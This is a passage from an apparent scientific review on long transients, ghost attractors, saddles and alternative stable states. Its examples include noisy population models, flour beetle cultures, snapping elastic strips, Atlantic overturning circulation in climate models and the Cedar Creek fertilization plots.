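The first passage time is the time a noisy system takes to reach a chosen level for the first time. It has a meaning whether or not a stable state exists, which makes it useful on both sides of a fold, and Poulsen, Plunkett and Reimer (2024) apply it to long transients in *First Passage Times of Long Transient Dynamics in Ecology*. For the ghost equation with noise, *dx* = (*μ* + *x*²)*dt* + *σ dW*, the average time for the whole passage is

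$$T = \frac{2\sqrt{2\pi}}{\sigma}\int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\mu w^2 + w^6/6}{\sigma^2}\right)dw$$

where *w* is only a variable of integration. With *σ* = 0.01, this gives the following times:

| *μ* | Time without noise | Average time with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (ghost) | 99 | 89 |
| 0 (fold) | infinite | 135 |
| −0.001 (stable state) | infinite | 276 |
| −0.002 (stable state) | infinite | 900 |
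| −0.003 (stable state) | infinite | 5,000 |

A stable state appears as *μ* falls below zero, but the average passage time simply keeps rising. Nobody could locate the fold from these times alone. Further into the stable region the result approaches Kramers' formula, which here becomes

$$T \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{|\mu|}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{8|\mu|^{3/2}}{3\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first factor is the lifetime of a ghost at the same distance beyond the fold. The barrier multiplies it by the exponential.

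Noise makes it harder to say what "stable" means. Even very weak noise will eventually make a system switch, and Hastings and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether it does so on a realistic time scale. Any finite population will also eventually die out through chance variation in births and deaths, which would make every population on Earth a transient. Hastings and colleagues suggest ignoring this where extinction would take too long to be of ecological interest. They also count an endless series of noise-driven switches between two states as a sequence of transients, though they concede that this is "perhaps, an arbitrary decision".

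The best way to distinguish a stable state from a ghost is probably by how the time a system spends there depends on noise. If the exponent in Kramers' formula is 4, halving the noise amplitude lengthens the stay in a stable state about 160,000-fold. Exactly at the fold, halving it lengthens the passage by 59 per cent, and well past the fold it barely changes the passage time. Calling a state stable rather than a ghost therefore means claiming that it would last vastly longer in calmer conditions instead of ending anyway.

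Noise also narrows hysteresis. Hastings and colleagues describe networks of plants and pollinators in which the driver is the rate at which species decline. Noise can make the network collapse before the rising rate reaches one fold, and recover before the falling rate reaches the other. The rates at which the network collapses and recovers are not fixed, because a longer wait at each level gives noise more chances to cause a switch. If the driver moved slowly enough, the gap between collapse and recovery would therefore close even in a system with two stable states. The area of a hysteresis loop approaches a positive value only if the driver moves slowly compared with the return time but quickly compared with the escape time.

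### Shorter, longer and new transients

A simulation by Hastings and colleagues shows how noise can create long transients in a system that has none without it. The model describes a population that declines when it becomes too rare:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(x-0.3)(1-x) + 0.01$$

The model has one stable state close to extinction and another at high numbers, and the noise was proportional to the population. With a noise strength of 0.1, the population stayed near whichever stable state it started from. At 0.6, it stayed near one state for a long time, switched quickly to the other, and later switched back. At 5, the noise dominated the dynamics, and neither state was recognisable.

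Noise affects ghosts and saddles differently. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, simulated the ghost equation with a second variable that decays to zero, running it 30 times at each noise level. Near a saddle, the system spent steadily less time moving slowly as noise increased. Near a ghost with *μ* = 0.01, this time stayed constant while noise increased by two orders of magnitude, and fell by half only at a noise strength of about 0.1.

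Ghosts are not always this robust to noise. In a simple population model with parameters very near a fold, noise proportional to the population considerably shortens the expected stay near the ghost. The formula for the average passage time suggests why the results differ. Noise has little effect until *σ* exceeds about *μ*^(3/4). With *σ* = 0.01, the average passage time stays at 31 time units when *μ* = 0.01 but falls from 314 to 128 when *μ* = 0.0001. Noise therefore has the greatest effect on the ghosts that would last longest without it. When the parameters of the population model are changed so that two stable states exist, noise makes the population jump between them, and the resulting record resembles a long transient.

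The fragility of saddles also depends on the kind of noise. Koch and colleagues used noise that pushes in every direction, including the one in which the saddle repels, so their result does not apply to saddles that most disturbances cannot push the system away from, such as a habitat that no invader has reached. Where noise can act in every direction, it strongly affects repeated crawl-bys. Koch and colleagues compared a cycle that passes three saddles with one that passes four ghosts. As noise increased, the rounds past the saddles became much shorter, and at a strength of about 0.001 the system already spent more of each round moving between saddles than lingering near them. The average length of a round past the ghosts hardly changed over a wide range of noise. If plateaus in a noisy system recur with similar lengths, ghosts are therefore a more likely explanation than saddles.

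Repeated disturbances in one direction can make a transient much longer by holding the system near a saddle or a ghost. Hastings and colleagues note that for any state of a system and any time interval, some kick repeated at that interval will hold the system at that state. For example, a fish stock that people harvest every year settles well below its undisturbed level, although its own growth has no equilibrium there. Someone unaware of the harvest could easily conclude that the stock had a second stable state.

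Noise can also keep a system from ever completing its return to equilibrium. Dungeness crab numbers along the west coast of the United States fluctuate in a way that looks chaotic. Researchers who fitted a model to the records found that the population was returning toward a stable equilibrium, slowly and with oscillations, but random disturbances repeatedly knocked it away.

Noise can either sustain chaos or end it. In the model from *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* (2026), larger systems fluctuate chaotically for a while and then stop, but above a critical noise level the fluctuations become effectively permanent. Morozov and colleagues describe systems where noise occasionally allows an escape from chaos that would otherwise last forever. As the noise weakens, the average wait for an escape can grow as the exponential of an exponential, so the chaos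 can be permanent in practice.

### Two peaks from one stable state

Without experiments, ecologists often look at how long a system stays in each condition or how much area each condition covers. Tropical tree cover, for example, clusters around one value for forest and another for savanna, and ecologists commonly treat two such clusters as evidence of two stable states.

Abbott and Dakos tested this inference on the textbook model of two competing species, with random arrivals and departures. The species coexist in a single stable state when competition between them is weak, but strong competition creates two stable states because whichever species is established keeps the other out. Abbott and Dakos combined 50 strengths of competition with 50 levels of noise and ran each of the 2,500 combinations 50 times, for 1,000 time units per run. They counted the clusters in the two population sizes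 over the second half of each run by fitting between one and five bell-shaped distributions.

Weak noise gave one peak whether the model had one stable state or two, and very strong noise obscured the effects of the biology. Two peaks were likely in both cases at noise levels of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. With one stable state, the extra peaks came from saddles at which one species is missing. Noise carried the community close to a saddle, and the community was slow to leave. In one run, the first species alternated between its coexistence level of about 0.56 and levels closer to the saddles, and the record looked much like one from a run with two stable states.

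Abbott and Dakos had hoped that the noise level needed to produce two peaks would show whether a system has one stable state or two. Their answer is "maybe but probably not". With only one stable state, two peaks generally needed more noise, and the number of peaks varied more from run to run. But the differences were too small to be useful for a single system with nothing to compare it with. The order reversed when the noise was proportional to population size, with two peaks appearing at a noise level of about 0.3 for one stable state and 0.45 for two. In earlier work on a different model, Abbott and Nolting found that neither the variance of the populations nor several statistical tests for two peaks separated the cases.

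Two peaks suggest that the system, or its driver, lingers in two conditions. If the driver does not explain this, the peaks may indicate a saddle or a ghost that could become a stable state under other conditions. A well-tested model with only one stable state can also produce two peaks once it includes noise, so they are not a reason to reject it.

### Alternative transient states

Another common argument for alternative stable states compares places instead of times. If plots with the same soil and climate have received the same species but contain different communities, their histories seem to have led to different final states, but the plots may all still be approaching the same one. Fukami and Nakajima (2011), in *Community assembly*, call such communities alternative transient states if each species has arrived several times and the populations have gone through several generations.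 These requirements exclude plots that differ only because they are very young.

Fukami and Nakajima simulated plants on a ring of 2,000 cells, each with its own growing conditions and room for one individual. Every year, each of 30 species had a 5 per cent chance of sending 20 seeds from outside. When several species reached an empty cell, the one best suited to the cell's conditions occupied it. In some simulations, a species also gained an advantage in cells next to its own kind, as can happen when plants change the soil in their favour. This feedback could produce alternative stable states. They varied the strength of the feedback, the death rate and the variety of growing conditions to create 36 scenarios. For each scenario, they assembled sets of ten communities with different histories of arrival.

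They measured how much history mattered by dividing the number of species found across all ten communities by the average number in a single community. This ratio is 1 if all ten contain the same species. They mainly compared generation 60, when the communities were still changing, with generation 1,600, long after species had stopped establishing or disappearing in substantial numbers.

In some pairs of scenarios, the one with more variation between communities at generation 60 also had more at generation 1,600. In others, the two differed for about 150 generations and then converged, or looked the same for about 150 generations and then diverged. Sometimes the ranking reversed. In one pair, the scenario with stronger feedback had fewer distinct communities until about generation 70 but more at the end. In the other scenario, a low death rate and uniform growing conditions kept communities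 different for longer, but they reached fewer final states. Someone who surveyed both at generation 60 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where history has lasting effects.

Sixty generations is a fairly long time in this model. With a death rate of 10 per cent a year, more than 99 per cent of the original plants have died by then. Each species has arrived three times on average, and a newly arrived species needs only about three generations to reach its full numbers.

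Fukami and Nakajima found the same reversal in a much simpler model of grazed vegetation, which has one stable state at a grazing rate of 1.60 and two at 1.63. They started the vegetation at 50 different levels, up to half of its full biomass. At 1.60, the lowest starts lingered near a ghost while the higher ones recovered quickly, so the vegetation levels were far apart between about 10 and 40 time units and came together by about 90. At 1.63, the levels separated permanently but more slowly, so for a while they varied more with one stable state than with two.

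Evidence from real communities is limited and mostly comes from laboratory microbes. In one experiment, communities with different histories stayed distinct for 20 to 40 generations after the last species arrived and then converged. Plant communities in Californian vernal pools (ponds that dry out each year) lost their initial differences after about three years. On an abandoned farm field, communities were still converging after nine years. A survey on a single date therefore cannot distinguish short-lived differences between plots from lasting ones.

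### The limits of a single record

Morozov and colleagues argue that any system with a stable equilibrium has a counterpart in which the same point is a slow saddle. This argument applies to every finite record. They construct the counterpart by taking a system with two variables, *d**u***/*dt* = *f*(***u***), and multiplying the right-hand side by a second function, which has to act differently on the two variables because a common positive factor would only change their speed. They conclude that any crawl-by past a saddle could equally be the permanent behaviour of some other system.

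Suppose again that a native plant fills its habitat and that an invader holds 0.01 per cent of it. The native-only state is stable if the invader declines at a rate of 0.01 a year, and a saddle if it grows at that rate. After 30 years the invader has 0.0074 per cent of the habitat in the first case and 0.0135 per cent in the second, a difference that hardly any survey could detect. In the second case it will reach 10 per cent after about 690 years. A longer or more precise record would distinguish these two systems, but not a pair with rates close enough to zero. Researchers can use a record alone to put an upper limit on how fast a system is leaving its present state, but not to show that it is staying there.

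This does not make the two explanations equally likely. The same objection applies to almost any law inferred from finite data, and knowledge of how the two plants compete might rule out such a small growth rate. The difference may not matter to somebody planning for the next 20 years, but it does matter when people treat the fact that a system has not changed back so far as proof that it cannot.

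Noise makes even fairly fast departures hard to detect. If a system drifts at a steady speed under random pushes of strength *σ*, the speed estimated from a record of length *L* has a standard error of *σ*/√*L*. Measuring more often does not reduce this error, because it comes from the pushes, not the instruments. Near a ghost the slowest speed is *μ*, so distinguishing it from zero by two standard errors requires a record of length 4*σ*²/*μ*². With *σ* = 0.01 and *μ* = 0.01, that is only 4 time units out of a passage of 31. With *μ* = 0.001 it is 400 time units, but the whole passage lasts only 89 on average, so the system would usually be gone before anyone could establish that it was moving.

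More passages help because their random errors partly cancel. In the population model with noise proportional to the population, a single record can contain some evidence of a ghost, but the model's parameters are hard to estimate from it. More records improve the inference. Repeated runs are easy to produce on a computer, but the nearest equivalent in nature is a group of similar lakes or plots, whose differences in depth, soil and history can look like the effects of chance.

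Managers usually have to act before they know whether a system is in a long transient or a stable state. Boettiger (2021), in *Ecological management of stochastic systems with long transients*, shows that mistaking a transient for an equilibrium can mislead them. He also finds that managers who keep adapting their strategy can discover successful actions despite imperfect knowledge, partly because intervening can produce information that passive observation does not.

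## Laboratory and climate-model experiments that reverse the driver

Laboratory and computer experiments avoid many of the limits of a single record. Researchers can hold the driver at a chosen value, repeat a run from almost the same starting point, and keep watching long after a field study would have ended. They can also search for the fold by moving the driver until the system jumps. These experiments range from plastic strips that move in a fraction of a second to simulated oceans that take thousands of years to settle.

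### Strips that snap and shells that wait

A thin plastic strip bends into an arch when its ends move closer together. If one clamp holds its end at an angle and the other holds its end flat, the arch has two stable shapes, a natural one and an inverted one. The driver is the distance between the ends. As this distance increases again, the inverted shape disappears at a fold and the strip snaps to the natural shape.

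Gomez, Moulton and Vella (2016), in *Critical slowing down in purely elastic 'snap-through' instabilities*, timed this snap in strips of plastic and steel 14 to 43 centimetres long. Small knocks always set the strip off slightly before the fold, so they located the fold by moving the ends apart in small steps and fitting a parabola to the position of the midpoint. They then moved the ends slightly farther apart than at the fold, held the midpoint at its fold position with a metal ruler, lowered the ruler and filmed the snap at 1,000 frames a second.

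The strips have very little friction, so near the fold the driver sets their acceleration and not their speed. The ghost equation becomes

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = \mu + x^2$$

The slow stretch is still about √*μ* wide. Covering that distance at an acceleration of about *μ* takes a time proportional to the square root of √*μ*/*μ*, which is *μ*^(−1/4). With friction, the exponent is −1/2, as for the lake.

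The measurements agreed with the exponent of −1/4. Gomez and colleagues divided each snap time by the strip's elastic timescale, which depends on its length, thickness, density and stiffness. The results for all five strips fell close to a single curve, 0.179*μ*^(−1/4), with no adjustable constants. Here *μ* measures how far the strip is past the fold, combining the clamp angle with the distance between the ends.

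For a plastic strip 24 centimetres long, the elastic timescale is about 0.28 seconds. With the ends 0.21 millimetres past the fold, *μ* is about 0.018 and the formula gives a snap time of 0.13 seconds. Setting the strip ten times closer to the fold would make the snap take 1.8 times as long, or 3.2 times as long with friction. Without friction, the strip would have to be 10,000 times closer to the fold for the snap to take ten times as long.

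The ghost delays the strips only slightly. Gomez and colleagues point out that at the distances from the fold they could reach, the snap took about as long as the elastic timescale. They could measure changes in the distance between the ends only to within 0.2 millimetres, about the same as the distance past the fold in the example above.

The films also show the difference between a ghost and an equilibrium that has become unstable. If both clamps hold the strip at the same angle, the inverted shape becomes unstable before it ceases to exist, and small displacements from it grow exponentially. Past the fold, the midpoint's displacement instead grew in proportion to the square of the time since release. But this test needs a known start time. *Delayed bifurcation in elastic snap-through instabilities* (2020) notes that the snap began when a constraint holding the strips in place was suddenly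 removed. A lake usually reaches a fold while its driver is still changing, and nobody knows exactly when its passage began.

Rubber popper toys take much longer to snap. The small dome, turned inside out and placed on a table, may sit for several tens of seconds before it jumps, although its elastic timescale is about a millisecond. For the strip formula to give a ghost lasting ten seconds, the popper would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁹ of the fold, which is implausibly close.

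Gomez, Moulton and Vella (2018), in *Dynamics of viscoelastic snap-through*, analyse a different cause, which engineers call pseudo-bistability. When rubber is held in a bent shape, it slowly relaxes and its effective stiffness changes. A dome that would have sprung back at once can then stay inverted after its release. The rubber slowly returns towards its original condition until it can no longer support the inverted shape, and the dome snaps back. The stress inside the rubber is a slow variable, and someone who watched only the shape would see what looked like a second stable state end for no visible reason.

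*Delayed instabilities in viscoelastic solids through a metric description* (2017) reports an experiment with silicone rubber cones. Thin cones had two stable shapes, and thick ones snapped back immediately. The researchers expected cones of intermediate thickness to become temporarily stable if held inverted for long enough, so they held them inverted for about a minute, let go and timed the return. According to Gomez and colleagues, other experiments on domes and arches have also found that the delay before snapping back requires a minimum holding time. The delay also occurs only in a narrow range of shapes or thicknesses close to true bistability, and it appears to grow without limit towards the end of that range.

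The model of Gomez and colleagues has a single moving mass held by springs, one of them viscoelastic. Creep alone is enough to delay the snap, although a ghost can slow it further. The two mechanisms should respond differently to a longer push. Holding a popper inverted for longer makes it return more slowly, but holding a purely elastic strip for longer should make no difference. Lakes resemble the popper, since more years of pollution put more phosphorus into the mud. Unlike most lakes, however, the popper starts fully relaxed, and the experimenter knows when the push began.

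### Beetles near a saddle

The best-known laboratory case of a crawl-by comes from the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. In an experiment that David Jillson published in 1980, four cultures each began with 75 young larvae and 30 adults in 20 grams of flour. Jillson counted the larvae, pupae and adults every two weeks for 70 weeks. In replicate 13, the numbers of larvae and pupae swung widely from one count to the next. In replicate 20, they stayed low and nearly constant from about week 10 to week 40, then began to swing in the same way. At week 30, the two cultures looked as if they were in different stable states, even though they had the same history and food.

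Cushing, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *Moving toward an unstable equilibrium*, explained the difference with a model in which beetles eat their own young:

$$L_{t+1} = bA_t\,e^{-c_1L_t-c_2A_t},\qquad P_{t+1}=(1-m_1)L_t,\qquad A_{t+1}=P_t\,e^{-c_3A_t}+(1-m_2)A_t$$

*L*, *P* and *A* are the numbers of larvae, pupae and adults, and one step is two weeks. The exponential terms are the chances that an egg escapes being eaten by larvae and adults and that a pupa escapes being eaten by adults. The constants *m*₁ and *m*₂ are death rates from other causes. The researchers estimated adult deaths directly from the counts of dead beetles. They chose the other constants to minimise the error in predicting each count from the previous one, using the same constants for all four cultures.

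The fitted model has a saddle equilibrium at about 31 larvae, 16 pupae and 57 adults. The model's only stable state is a cycle in which the number of larvae alternates between zero and about 266. Near the saddle, deviations in the repelling direction grow by a factor of 1.76 every two weeks, so a deviation of one larva becomes about 30 in 12 weeks. A culture can therefore avoid large oscillations for 30 weeks only if it comes very close to the path that leads into the saddle. Cushing and colleagues conclude that a chance disturbance moved replicate 20 close to that path around week 10.

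To check this, they measured each culture's distance from the saddle and the angle between its direction of movement and the direction in which the saddle repels. In replicate 20, the distance fell for many weeks while the culture moved across the repelling direction. Just before week 40 the distance began to rise, and the culture turned to move along that direction. Replicate 13 showed no such pattern during those weeks, although it may have passed near the saddle briefly at the start.

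This is strong evidence for a laboratory culture, mainly because the counts continued until replicate 20 had joined the same cycle as replicate 13. The same four cultures supplied both the model's constants and the evidence, so this is not an independent test of the model. The quiet phase was shorter than later accounts suggest. Hastings and colleagues list it as 70 weeks in their table of long transients, but the whole experiment lasted 70 weeks.

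Cushing and colleagues warned that ecologists could mistake the effects of a saddle for noise-driven jumps between several stable states. The same team then tested a case where their model did predict two stable states in *Multiple Attractors, Saddles, and Population Dynamics in Periodic Habitats* (Henson, Costantino and colleagues, 1999). They moved beetles between 28 and 12 grams of flour every two weeks. The two stable states were cycles, one with more than 300 adults and the other with about 130 to 140. The team took the model's constants from earlier data without refitting them to the new experiment.

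Three cultures started near the higher cycle and stayed there. Three others started near the lower cycle and all left it, two by about week 20 and the third around week 62. When Henson and colleagues added random disturbances to the model, simulated populations also eventually jumped from the lower cycle to the higher one. So within about 20 weeks, two cultures had left a state that is stable in the model, while another culture had spent 30 weeks near a saddle, an unstable state. How long a population stays near a state is therefore a poor guide to whether that state is stable, even in closely controlled cultures of the same species.

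The lower cycle is also in some doubt, because in the model it disappears at a fold when the swing in flour reaches 42 per cent of the average, and the experiment used 40 per cent. Henson and colleagues acknowledge that their constants did not predict the exact position of the higher cycle well. If the fold's position was off by a similar amount, the lower cycle could have been a ghost. The team also added and removed beetles at each count to keep egg cannibalism and adult deaths at the rates the model required, which nobody can do for a wild population. The experiments show that a good model can identify a saddle, but most wild populations have neither such a model nor the repeated cultures needed to test it.

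### A freshwater loop in the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The flow is about 17 million cubic metres a second, or 17 sverdrups. A strong circulation helps maintain itself because it brings the salt that makes northern water dense enough to sink. If rain or melting ice adds fresh water, the circulation weakens and brings less salt, which weakens it further. This feedback can give the circulation two stable states, one strong and one weak.

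Van Westen and Dijkstra tested for alternative stable states in the Community Earth System Model, a detailed global climate model. *The Role of Sea-ice Processes on the Probability of AMOC Transitions* (2024) describes how they raised the freshwater input to the North Atlantic by 0.0003 sverdrups a year for 2,200 years and then lowered it at the same rate. The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapsed around year 1,750, at an input of about 0.525 sverdrups, and recovered only around year 4,100, when the input had fallen to about 0.09. The hysteresis loop was therefore about 0.435 sverdrups wide.

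To find out how much of this was lag, the researchers started new runs from the rising and falling parts of the loop and held the input fixed at 0.18 or 0.45. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, report that these runs lasted 500 years and reached a strong and a weak steady state at each level. They put the fold at which the strong state disappears at about 0.5 sverdrups. The loop then divides roughly as follows:

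| Freshwater input (sverdrups) | Share of the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 to 0.18 | 21% | Weak state seen only while the input was falling; lag or bistability |
| 0.18 to 0.45 | 62% | Both states lasted 500 years at each end of the range; bistability |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 11% | Strong state expected up to the estimated fold; probably bistability |
| 0.50 to 0.525 | 6% | Past the estimated fold; lag |

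Bistability therefore accounted for most of the loop, and the lag at the upper end was only about 80 years of ramping. A slower ramp should reduce this lag. *The Effects of a Constructed Closure of the Bering Strait* (2025) ran a loop of 48,000 model years at a twelfth of this speed. If the two-thirds law for overshoot applies, the lag there would be about a fifth as large.

### Holding carbon dioxide fixed for thousands of years

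A 500-year simulation may be too short to rule out a ghost attractor. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, used a simpler climate model that simulates about 700 years a day on one processor. With carbon dioxide at 360 parts per million, the 1995 level, both a strong and a weak circulation persisted through 4,000-year runs.

They also located the saddle between the strong and weak states. They started runs at points between the two states, found neighbouring points from which one run recovered and the other collapsed, and repeatedly narrowed the gap between those points. The circulation on this saddle swings by 3 to 10 sverdrups about every 118 years.

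At 460 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a run that began in the strong state kept a fairly strong circulation for 1,300 years. The flow then dropped below 5 sverdrups and swung up and down six times, as it does on the saddle. It recovered to 22 sverdrups, more than its original strength, then collapsed for good 2,700 years after the start. Carbon dioxide stayed constant throughout, so nothing outside the system caused either the recovery or the collapse.

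Another 11 runs at this level started from nearly identical conditions. Some collapsed after 400 to 500 years, others took more than 6,000, and two had not collapsed after 7,000. Börner and colleagues think that the strong state merged with the saddle at some level between 360 and 460 parts per million and left a ghost behind. Alternatively, the strong state may still exist at 460, and the runs may have started outside the range of conditions that lead to it. They argue against this because the regions occupied by the former strong state and the saddle now run into each other. The model also left the strong state quickly at 500 and 540 parts per million, as expected further from a fold.

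They expect the two surviving runs to collapse eventually. They base this prediction on the model's overall behaviour, because even a 7,000-year run cannot show what would happen after it ends.

The 500-year freshwater runs are stronger evidence for bistability than their length suggests. The strong circulation persisted for 250 years after the freshwater input passed 0.45 sverdrups, while the input kept rising. The weak circulation persisted for about 300 years after the input fell below 0.18 sverdrups. If either state had been a ghost at those levels, the input would have been moving away from that state's fold, which should have made the ghost shorter-lived. Bistability between the two levels is therefore more likely, at least in that model.

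### When the speed of the ramp decides the outcome

Some climate experiments find only lag. In *The effect of CO2 ramping rate on the transient weakening*, Hankel doubled carbon dioxide from 285 to 569 parts per million in another version of the Community Earth System Model. Seven runs doubled it over periods of 18 to 1,109 years, and an eighth doubled it at once. Hankel then held the level fixed for more than a thousand years.

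The circulation weakened in every run and then recovered to its pre-industrial strength, even though carbon dioxide stayed high. The whole weakening was therefore a temporary departure from a single state. The circulation weakened more when carbon dioxide rose faster, up to a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. Above that rate, the speed of the increase made little difference. Carbon dioxide is now rising slightly faster than 0.5 per cent a year.

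Hankel traces the effect of speed to sea ice. A weaker circulation carries less heat north, so more ice forms in the Arctic, drifts south and melts, and the meltwater weakens the circulation further. During a slow increase, the upper ocean has time to warm, and the warmer water partly makes up for the weaker flow.

These runs do not rule out a second state at higher levels of carbon dioxide. Hankel notes that a doubling may have been too small an increase and that this version of the model may not have more than one stable state. No run lowered carbon dioxide again, so the experiment did not measure a return path.

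Van Westen and colleagues found that how fast carbon dioxide rose could determine whether the circulation stayed strong or collapsed. They kept the freshwater input at 0.45 sverdrups, where their model has two stable states at pre-industrial levels of carbon dioxide, and raised carbon dioxide to about four times its pre-industrial level. The circulation stayed strong throughout when the increase was 0.5 parts per million a year, even with 5.5°C of warming, but collapsed at about 2°C of warming when the increase was 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year.

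In the slow run, northern surface water and deep water became lighter at about the same rate, so surface water could still sink. In the fast runs, the surface water became lighter first and the sinking stopped. This is rate-induced tipping, in which the driver changes too fast for the system to follow a state that still exists. In terms of Scheffer's marble, the valley moves sideways so quickly that the marble ends up on the far side of a hill.

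A fast ramp can therefore produce a rate-dependent loop, but if the system has a second stable state, it may also settle there. A slow ramp can miss this second state, so someone who saw only the slow run might conclude that the circulation has a single state, although the freshwater experiments found two.

It is not yet clear whether the collapses were permanent. Van Westen and colleagues also ran scenarios in which greenhouse gas levels stopped changing in 2100. In the middle and high scenarios, the circulation was still very weak in 2500, but they say this does not guarantee that it would stay weak. Börner and colleagues compared three runs of another climate model under the same middling emissions scenario. The circulation began to recover around 2100 in one run and after 2200 in another. In the third, it was still weak in 2500 but eventually recovered too. It is therefore unknown how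 much of the collapse in van Westen and colleagues' runs was lag, whereas all of the weakening in Hankel's runs was lag.

Reversing the driver soon enough can prevent a collapse even after the driver has passed a fold. *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (2025) uses a model that divides the ocean into a few large boxes. The larger the excess of fresh water in this model, the sooner it had to end for the circulation to survive. This fits the behaviour of ghosts, which last longest just past the fold.

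None of these runs can show how many stable states the real Atlantic has. The freshwater threshold in the detailed model is about 65 times the present rate of melting from Greenland, and van Westen and colleagues think the real circulation is probably closer to tipping. Eleven simpler climate models were given the same freshwater test. *Conservation Constraints and Distributed Advective Memory in a Reduced Model* (2026) reports that today's climate fell in the range with two stable states in seven models and in the range with one in the other four. Their loops were 0.2 to 0.5 sverdrups wide.

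## Two grassland experiments that stopped fertilizing

In a few grasslands, researchers have raised a driver, returned it to its original level and then monitored replicate plots for decades. At Cedar Creek, a research reserve in Minnesota, heavily fertilized plots seemed for 20 years to have settled into a second stable state, then apparently began to recover. At Park Grass, an English hay meadow, plots that had been fertilized for far longer recovered much sooner.

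### Ten years of nitrogen at Cedar Creek

The Cedar Creek experiment is in a field with poor, sandy soil that farmers abandoned in 1934. Researchers tilled it in 1982 and marked out 54 plots, 4 metres square and a metre apart. Six control plots received nothing. The other 48 received phosphorus, potassium and other nutrients every year, plus nitrogen at one of eight annual rates from 0 to about 270 kilograms per hectare, with six plots at each rate. Rain and dust added roughly 9 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year to all the plots. In 1992 the researchers stopped fertilizing three randomly chosen plots at each rate and continued fertilizing the other three.

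The researchers counted species by clipping a strip 10 centimetres wide and 3 metres long in each plot, about 2 per cent of its area, then sorting and weighing the plants. They did this every year until 1994, in most years until 2004, and then only in 2008 and 2011 before regular surveys resumed in 2015.

Isbell, Tilman and colleagues (2013) analysed the first 30 years in *Low biodiversity state persists two decades after cessation of nutrient enrichment*. At the three highest rates, 95 kilograms and above, the number of species fell well below that in the controls within ten years. Quackgrass, a European species, took over many of these plots. Among the plots where fertilizing stopped after ten years, those that had received 20 to 54 kilograms recovered to control levels, but those that had received the high rates had not recovered even after 20 years without fertilizer. Their species numbers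 were not significantly different from those in plots fertilized at the same rates for all 30 years.

Isbell and colleagues suspected a second stable state partly because soil nitrate, a form of nitrogen that plants take up, fell quickly once the fertilizing ended, but the number of plant species did not recover. A graph of species number against soil nitrate therefore forms a loop. The loop has few points because the team measured nitrate in only four years and used an average from the control plots as the starting value for 1982. It could also be a rate-dependent loop, which would form if the plants responded more slowly than the nitrate.

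Isbell and colleagues counter that individual plots could change very fast. The number of species in a plot sometimes rose by 10 or fell by 12 in a year, and quackgrass's share of the plant mass rose by as much as 99 percentage points and fell by as much as 94. Some of these jumps may come from sampling such a narrow strip, but they make it unlikely that slow growth alone kept the other species away. We can't tell from them whether the plots were in a second stable state or near a saddle or a ghost, because a system can also leave a saddle or a ghost quickly after a long wait.

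Quackgrass was also usually either scarce or almost the only plant in the strip, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution. This is weak evidence for alternative stable states. Abbott and Dakos obtained two peaks from a model with one stable state, as noise carried the system close to a saddle. The Cedar Creek test pooled plots at every fertilizer rate, so two peaks would appear if quackgrass dominated at high rates and was scarce at low ones, even with only one stable state at each rate. It also treated repeated counts of the same plots as separate observations.

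Other evidence in the same paper counts against a second stable state. In nearby trials without fertilizer, native grasses displaced quackgrass and Kentucky bluegrass, another European species, even when the researchers sowed the natives into established stands of the European grasses. Isbell and colleagues take this to suggest that the low-diversity state is unstable without fertilizer. In the formerly fertilized plots, bluegrass was increasing alongside quackgrass, so the community was still changing. They describe the state as "competitively persistent, and perhaps truly stable", but they could not rule out a very slow recovery, which might happen if the plots were gradually losing nitrogen from the fertilizer.

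### Recovery in the third decade

*Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity* (He, Barry and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2023. In the plots that had received high rates for ten years, species number began to recover only in the third decade after the fertilizing stopped, and was still below control levels at the start of the fourth. The 2013 analysis had ended with the 2011 survey, at the end of the second decade, and the next survey came four years later, so nobody knows exactly when the recovery began. Plant mass, by contrast, returned to roughly the control level within a few years, so someone who measured only plant mass would have concluded that the plots recovered promptly.

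He and colleagues also report what happened when fertilizing stopped a second time. In 2014 the researchers divided each plot that was still receiving fertilizer and stopped fertilizing the larger part, after 32 years. Plots fertilized for ten years at moderate rates, up to 54 kilograms, had recovered within a decade of stopping, but those fertilized for 32 years at the same rates did not. The total dose may explain much of this difference, since 32 years at 54 kilograms supply about 1,730 kilograms per hectare, compared with 950 from ten years at 95. The rubber poppers of the previous section also return more slowly the longer they are held inverted.

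The comparison between 10 and 32 years is not entirely fair, however. A one-metre gap separated the 1992 plots from their neighbours, but each 2014 plot shares an edge with a strip that still receives fertilizer, so nutrients or quackgrass may spread into it. The two groups also spent their first decade of recovery in different years, with different weather and different controls.

The control plots, which serve as the baseline, also lost species. He and colleagues suggest that the cause could be nitrogen from the air, regrowth after the tilling, or the lack of mowing and fire. The baseline at Cedar Creek has shifted in other ways too. *Ecosystem recovery from disturbance depends on nutrient supply rate* reports that the effects of tilling on diversity stayed hidden for 15 years, after which diversity began to rise in unfertilized plots.

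He and colleagues measure recovery relative to the controls, so part of the gap may have closed because the controls declined. This matters less for the question of alternative stable states, which depends on whether plots with different histories end up alike under the same present conditions, even if those conditions differ from the ones in 1982. But how the controls declined does matter, because Isbell and colleagues had already noticed quackgrass invading some of them. If the gap closed because controls were moving into the low-diversity state, the convergence would not show whether plots can leave that state.

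He and colleagues also found no significant trend over time in species number relative to the controls. This does not rule out a late recovery, because their model fitted one trend to all the treatments from 1982 to 2023, including the plots that never stopped receiving fertilizer and the years before the others stopped. Early losses and late gains could cancel out. The model had no separate trend for the plots with the apparent late recovery, of which there are only nine, three at each of the three high rates. The evidence for their recovery is the shape of their averaged trajectories, which is weaker than a test of the trend in those nine plots would be.

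### Litter, leftover nitrogen and missing seeds

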